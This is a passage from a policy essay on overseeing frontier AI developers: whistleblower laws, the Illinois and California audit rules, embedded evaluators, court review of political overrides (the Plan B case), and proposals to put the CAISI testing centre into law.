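| What they can report | Legal violations, or a danger linked to a catastrophic risk | Breaches of EU rules, including acts that defeat their purpose | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let others steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
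| Whom they can tell | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act | The company or authorities; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor |
| Main remedies | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees | Compensation and interim relief, under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |

In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The defence bill was still unsettled in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Any bill Congress hasn't passed lapses when its term ends in early January, and Grassley would then have to reintroduce his.

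Federal law could also remove protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a package of AI bills that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The original draft included whistleblower protections, but employees in California could end up with more or less protection than they have now, depending on the final text.

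### When nobody has broken a rule

An override can fall outside all these protections. In the earlier example about biological risk, the evaluators recommended safeguards although there was only about a 13% chance that the model had crossed the threshold. If the company's framework lets the chief executive decide how to treat that uncertainty, he could read the report, decline the safeguards and launch the model.

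He has followed the framework, so an evaluator in California has no breach to report. She could claim that the launch poses a specific and substantial danger, but her own best estimate puts the model below the threshold. She might still win in court, but few people would risk their careers on it. Grassley's bill would help by removing the 50-casualty minimum. But when American courts apply the "substantial and specific" standard to government employees, they consider how likely and how imminent the harm is, and a 13% chance that a model has crossed the threshold does not show that an attack is likely.

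CAISI's career staff already have the federal whistleblower protection that Grassley wants to extend to companies. But the law explicitly excludes disclosures about policy decisions that lawfully exercise an official's discretion, unless the employee reasonably believes they reveal a more serious problem, such as a legal violation or a substantial and specific danger. A 2012 amendment protects staff who report the suppression of technical information, on much the same condition. A CAISI researcher who merely thought it unwise to stop publishing assessments in June 2026, and told a reporter so, would probably have had no protection.

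Some gap in legal protection is justified, because if the law protected every public disclosure of a disagreement, leaders could hardly make contested decisions in private, and many of those decisions are reasonable ones about acceptable risk. A right to internal dissent fits these cases better, because the evaluator doesn't have to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Dissent rights and whistleblower protection could also support each other. If a developer promised in its legally binding framework to answer formal dissent in writing before a launch, a chief executive who ignored a dissent would violate the framework, and under SB 53 any employee could report that.

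### Leaks, delay and ordinary disagreement

The most serious objection to outside disclosure is that it could spread dangerous information. An evaluator who wants to prove that a model can help make a pathogen may have to show what the model wrote. The laws deal with this mainly by limiting who can receive a report. SB 53's special protections cover reports to authorities and responsible people inside the company, not to the press. The European directive generally protects someone who goes public only if earlier reports brought no adequate response in time, if the danger is imminent, or if reporting to the authorities would be useless or risky. But limiting the recipients works only if they can judge the reports, and the Institute for Law & AI argues that California's agencies still need to acquire that expertise.

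Delay is the stronger objection to internal dissent. Even the NRC's new target of 11 to 15 business days is longer than the week OpenAI allowed for its main safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024. A company could adapt the procedure by launching reversible changes on time and answering the dissent afterwards, but requiring a written reply before an irreversible release, even if that postpones the launch. A short deadline for the reply would stop one employee from holding up a release indefinitely.

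Leaders also worry that staff who lose an argument will report the decision as misconduct. Some will, and they won't always be right about the risk. Whistleblower laws guard against this by requiring employees to have a reasonable belief, though not proof, that they are reporting a violation or a danger. The NRC also checks whether it has already resolved an issue, which stops people from reopening the same dispute. A formal dissent procedure should reduce the problem further, because an employee who can get her disagreement recorded and answered has less need to call it a violation.

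## Outside review by auditors, courts and legally independent testers

Formal dissent and whistleblowing both require an insider willing to object. Auditors, judges and independent testers can examine a decision even if no employee speaks up, provided something prompts them to look and they can get the evidence. For AI, much of this outside review is still only planned. Illinois's audits start in 2028, the main voluntary schemes date from September 2026, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI has legal protection from the politicians above it.

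### What an Illinois audit will cover

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, Illinois's frontier AI safety law, on 6 July 2026 and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). California and New York have comparable laws, but only Illinois requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

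The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires any company that develops the largest models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, even if nobody has complained. The auditor can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

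The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and describe any important departure from them and the reason for it. She must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority.

This would come close to a public record of some overrides. If a framework requires a safety officer's signature and the chief executive launches without it, the auditor has to report that and explain why it happened. But if the framework lets the chief executive reject his advisers' recommendation, as OpenAI's does, rejecting it complies with the framework, and the auditor needn't mention it.

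The developer must publish the report within 30 days and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer chooses what to redact, within limits set by the law, and the officials also receive the redacted version. Nobody has to follow the auditor's recommendations. A developer that violates its own framework or skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, but only the attorney general can sue.

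Illinois lawmakers postponed the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that they also clarified the auditors' qualifications and the scope of the audit after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns. No developer has therefore had to undergo an Illinois audit yet, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

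### Following a framework and having a good one

A compliance auditor checks whether a company did what its framework requires, not whether the framework is strict enough. SB 315 sets few requirements for how strict the framework must be. A developer must describe how it sets its capability thresholds, but the law doesn't limit how high they can be.

If SB 315 had been in force in February 2026, with the RSP as Anthropic's framework under it, the auditor would have checked whether Anthropic published version 3.0 and a justification for it within 30 days. Anthropic published both at the same time, so it would have passed even though it dropped its duty to pause that month. The next audit would have measured the company against the new text.

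Compliance audits could make safety frameworks vaguer. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards than a promise to stop training when a model reaches a stated test score, so executives who expect annual audits have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

Judging whether a framework is adequate requires a standard from outside it. An auditor who supplies that standard has to decide how much danger the public should accept. That is partly a value judgement, and a private audit firm has no better claim to make it than the developer's chief executive does. California's legislators considered having the state write the standard. An earlier draft of SB 813, as described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have let auditors either check a model's compliance with state law or assess it against an "advanced safety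 standard".

The bill no longer includes that second kind of audit. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed the state-written standards and the proposed commission. The amendments also clarified that no company needs an audit to operate an AI system in California.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill in September. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organisations", which must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. These organisations could examine a model's risks as well as a company's paperwork, but only if the company invites them. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence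 Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary.

The trade association still opposed the bill, partly because the late-August version made an audit done to a recognised standard relevant in lawsuits over harm. It feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits to protect themselves. That pressure may be the most useful part of the scheme for anyone who wants outside review. The association objected more convincingly that the bill set no minimum level of experience for the organisations the state would endorse.

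### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois the developer both chooses and pays the auditor. The law prohibits financial interests between the two and payment that depends on the result, but it doesn't stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year because it disliked the last report. Even without being asked, an auditor who wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to be lenient.

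An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked strongly affects how truthfully they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the regulator instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some readings retaken as a check. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and their factories cut their pollution.

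The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment alone. A chimney measurement is also much easier to repeat than a judgement that a company "substantially complied". But Illinois adopted none of the three main changes. A cheaper improvement would be to have a board committee hire the auditor, as American law already requires for the financial auditors of listed companies. Management would then find it harder to drop an auditor for being blunt.

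California has tried to regulate AI auditors. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to join a public register from January 2029. Registered auditors can't review their own work and must declare any gaps in the evidence they could see. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem.

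An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could start working for the company a week after the audit ends. The law requires the auditor to give the report to the company but does not require the auditor to publish it.

California will register auditors but will not require AI developers to hire one. Audits will be mandatory in Illinois, which will not keep a register of auditors. A developer operating in both states could use a California-registered auditor for its Illinois audit, but neither law requires this.

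### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

An annual auditor reviews most decisions after they have been made. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The September news reports cover the two companies' promises but do not describe any evaluators already at work.

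Evaluators who see drafts and test results before a launch could catch problems an annual audit would miss. At Google, for example, an outsider who had read the original assessment of Bard could have told senior leaders that the reviewers recommended against launching it. The outsider could also have seen how much time testers had and what they asked for.

An evaluator embedded in an AI company depends on the company's permission. Unless a contract or a law provides otherwise, the evaluator can't demand documents, and the company can end the arrangement if it dislikes the evaluator's conclusions. The arrangement would be much more credible if each company named its evaluators and let them publish their disagreements and disclose when it had denied them access.

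On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A signatory that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

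The president's displeasure could be a real deterrent, since the administration had already taken two of Anthropic's models offline. But the company then has to satisfy the president, who may care about something other than the quality of its audit. A signature does at least give shareholders and journalists something to ask about, starting with who the auditor is and whether it works for the board or for management.

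### How a court reversed the health secretary

Courts have occasionally reversed politicians' decisions to overrule scientists. A clear American example concerns Plan B, an emergency contraceptive. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for prescription use in 1999 and allowed women aged 18 and over to buy it without a prescription in 2006, according to Judge Edward Korman's opinion in *Tummino v. Hamburg*.

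Campaigners had petitioned the FDA to remove the prescription requirement for everyone. In an earlier ruling in 2009, Korman threw out the agency's refusal because of what the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York called "overwhelming evidence of political pressure". That pressure dated from George W. Bush's presidency, and the next override came under Barack Obama.

By 2011 the FDA had concluded that Plan B was safe to sell without restrictions, according to FDA Law Blog's *Federal Court Orders FDA to Approve OTC Emergency Contraception Without Restrictions* (2013). That December Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, ordered the agency to reject the manufacturer's application for its one-pill version. She argued that some girls can become pregnant at 11 and that the company hadn't supplied enough data on the youngest users.

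Margaret Hamburg, who ran the FDA, publicly disagreed. "The science supported the decision to move forward," she said in an interview quoted by RAPS, a professional body for people who work in drug regulation. But she accepted that Congress had given the secretary the power to decide. Sebelius had used her legal authority to keep the existing restrictions, against the staff's finding and without new evidence.

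The manufacturer hadn't sued, so Korman reviewed Sebelius's reasoning indirectly, through the FDA's rejection of the campaigners' petition. The FDA had rejected the petition again five days after her order, citing the same missing data. In a later order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, Korman explained that her reasoning had forced the FDA to reject it, although the agency had tried to make its review look independent.

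American courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges check whether the official considered the relevant evidence, gave an explanation that fits it, and justified any departure from the agency's treatment of similar cases. They don't ask whether they would have made the same decision.

Sebelius failed on these points. The FDA had approved other non-prescription drugs without requiring separate studies of 11-year-olds, and she didn't adequately explain why Plan B, which very few 11-year-olds would ever use, was different. Korman called her action "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent", according to RAPS's *Judge Demolishes FDA's Plan B Appeal*.

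The judge required a reason that fitted the evidence, and a wish to avoid controversy before an election would not have qualified. He did not hold that a secretary must obey her scientists. Sebelius might well have won if she had found a danger specific to this drug, or had explained why the usual practice was wrong and changed it for comparable drugs too.

In April 2013 Korman gave the FDA 30 days to make the drug available without a prescription or an age limit. He let it restrict the order to the one-pill version if it really believed the two versions differed. The government appealed at first, then complied and dropped the case (Fisher 2022, *Tummino v. Von Eschenbach*). The campaigners won about 18 months after Sebelius's decision. An AI developer might release several generations of models in that time.

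### Why this seldom works for AI

The campaigners had three advantages that someone challenging an AI decision would usually lack. The decision was binding, the law let them file a petition that the agency had to answer, and the scientists' conclusion was in the agency's files.

A court can normally review only a "final" agency action, which the Supreme Court defined in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) as one that settles rights or duties or has legal consequences. If NIST removes a paragraph on bias from its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, companies remain free to test for bias, so a judge would probably dismiss a challenge to the removal before considering whether NIST had a good reason. The challenger would also need to show a concrete injury. A company whose contract requires it to follow a NIST document would be in a better position.

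The president is even harder to challenge, because the law that Korman applied covers agencies and the Supreme Court has held that the president isn't one. Courts can still review what an agency does to carry out a president's order.

Although the June 2026 order against Anthropic was plainly binding, Lutnick used export controls, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from court review of the reasons given. Anthropic could still have argued that he had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than arguing that he gave a poor reason. In any case, access returned in less than three weeks.

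Nobody can easily sue over the halt to CAISI's publications, because no law entitles the public to its assessments. Requests for existing records are the main exception, as in the lawsuit over the White House testing framework.

Even a judge willing to review a political override would have trouble doing so without a written technical finding. Korman could compare Sebelius's reasons with the FDA's review. If officials never ask CAISI for a recommendation, or get one by phone, a court has little to compare their decision with.

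Courts have little power to review company policies, because the duty to give a reasoned explanation applies to government. Shareholders can sue directors, but judges rarely second-guess a business decision that the directors made carefully and in good faith. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but under Delaware law shareholders must generally together own at least 2% of the shares to sue over how it balances profit against its social mission. An attorney general can act against a company that breaks its legally binding framework or misleads the public about it, but has little basis to act if the chief executive keeps wide discretion and describes it honestly.

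OpenAI is an exception because of the conditions it accepted when it reorganised. If it weakened its safety committee's agreed powers, California's attorney general could take it to court in San Francisco.

### Putting CAISI into law

Testers can report problems before harm occurs, which courts can seldom do, but testers need a secure enough position to report unwelcome findings. CAISI's many tasks aren't set out in statute, according to Transformer, so the administration can change or abandon them without asking Congress.

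The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June 2026, would establish the centre in law and authorise up to $20 million a year for it. A procedural rule blocked attempts to authorise more. The bill also orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more powers. MeriTalk reports that Representative Jay Obernolte has called for making the centre a permanent part of NIST. However, the draft Great American AI Act, from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have authorised $100 million and moved the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department, where it would license the organisations that audit AI models. Developers would have needed a licensed auditor but could have ignored its advice. The draft stalled because most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws.

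Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, War or State departments, because Commerce exists mainly to promote growth. But any department that housed the centre would have its own interests. The War Department buys AI models and was in a dispute with Anthropic, and the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

A permanent centre would be harder to abolish and might recruit more easily. But as Transformer describes it, the smaller bill would mainly let CAISI continue its present work and includes nothing that would have stopped officials from halting CAISI's publications.

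UK AISI's position shows that influence depends little on legal status. It is part of a government department, and ministers could reorganise it, as they showed when they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate to make it an independent public body, but the government had introduced no such bill by September 2026.

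Britain's institute has influence because it has money, staff whom developers trust, and close ties to the National Cyber Security Centre and the prime minister's office. A new prime minister could undo much of that in a few months. American officials could create similar influence without Congress, but only a law would make it hard for their successors to take it away.

| Protection | What it might have changed in 2026 | What it leaves open |
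|---|---|---|
| A fixed term for the director, with dismissal only for cause | Officials would have had to justify removing Collin Burns after four days | Pressure on more junior staff, and a poor director who can't be removed |
| A budget that one official can't cut | CAISI would have relied less on a two-year loan | Access to models, which money can't guarantee |
| A duty to publish | Officials would have needed a legal ground for each assessment they withheld | Classification, and the choice of which models to test |
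| A duty on decision-makers to answer findings | Lutnick would have had to respond to CAISI's results on Fable | A vague or dishonest answer |

A fixed term gives an official less protection from dismissal than it seems to. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after it published poor employment figures. She was less than halfway through a four-year term, but the law didn't limit his power to remove her. The Supreme Court has also restricted Congress's ability to protect the heads of powerful agencies from removal. A director who only tests and reports has a better case for protection than a regulator, but the courts might not agree.

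The bureau published its next monthly figures on schedule. It announces its release dates in advance, so a missing release would be obvious, and this probably protected its work better than the commissioner's term did. In his June letter, Senator Budd could only ask officials to let CAISI publish. If a law had required CAISI to publish an unclassified summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, he could have asked officials why they were breaking it.

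A federal tester's funding is hard to protect because Congress votes on it every year. Illinois charges large developers for the cost of administering its new law. A federal tester could do the same, but it would risk becoming dependent on the companies it tests.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, offers a precedent for the duty to answer. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in 1974 so that it could criticise the department freely. The board can't enforce its safety recommendations, but the transportation secretary must reply in writing within 90 days of receiving one and give reasons for any refusal. Recommendations about an AI model would need a much shorter deadline.

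### Scientific integrity policies and the 2025 order

Most American science agencies already have scientific integrity policies, which forbid officials from suppressing or altering findings for political reasons. A complaint usually triggers an inquiry. The investigator can establish what happened and recommend changes, but often can't punish anyone.

In September 2019 President Trump wrongly warned that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and local forecasters corrected him. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which like NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, then issued an unsigned statement criticising the forecasters. An outside panel found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had broken its integrity policy. The policy covered only NOAA, so the panel could do nothing about the Commerce officials who had pressed for the statement. Jacobs kept his job, and in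 2025 the Senate confirmed him as NOAA's head.

President Biden strengthened these policies in 2021 and had each agency put a senior career employee in charge of them. In May 2025 Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* reversed the Biden-era changes. It requires federal science to be reproducible, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest, among other things. Each agency head must put a "senior appointee" in charge of handling alleged violations. The appointee can have scientific information corrected and refer staff for discipline.

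Thousands of scientists objected to this arrangement in an open letter organised by the campaign group Stand Up for Science. They feared that appointees would use respectable standards to reject findings they disliked and punish the people who produced them.

The administration argues that scientists themselves endorse the standards, that public trust had fallen, and that earlier governments had also let politics into science. The order's best example is a federal agency's use of worst-case assumptions for fishing rules meant to protect right whales, an approach an appeals court rejected in 2023. The order also directs agencies to allow for dissenting scientific opinions, and appointees, unlike career staff, answer to an elected president.

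The whale example is fair, but it also shows why it matters who judges violations. The order discourages agencies from relying on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant. If an evaluator recommends safeguards because of a 13% chance that a model is dangerous, she might think the recommendation is sensible, while an appointee might call it overly precautionary. Under the order, the appointee's view prevails unless the agency head overrules him, and the evaluator could face discipline.

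The process looks weakest when the complaint is about an appointee. If a CAISI researcher accused a political official of changing a result, one of that official's colleagues would rule on the complaint. An inspector general or an outside panel, as in the hurricane case, would be a better judge, especially if its authority extended to the officials who gave the orders.

### Independence and democratic control

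One objection to protected testers is that voters can't remove them. A director with a six-year term could obstruct a president who had just won election on a promise of lighter rules. Testers also make choices that look technical but affect policy, such as which dangers to measure and how cautious to be about uncertain results. Kagan's argument for presidential control applies to those choices, and protecting testers takes some control away from elected leaders.

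How much authority outside review takes from elected officials depends on the tester's powers. If a tester can block a release, it makes the final decision about acceptable risk, so there is a strong case for letting elected officials reverse it. Publishing findings doesn't change who makes that decision. The US transportation secretary, for example, can refuse every recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board but must explain why, which gives voters more information about the secretary than they would have without an explanation.

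Leaders could also keep control over priorities. A president could tell CAISI in a public letter to study cyberattacks before biological weapons, and Congress could change its mandate or replace it. But they could no longer change a result, or suppress one because it was inconvenient.
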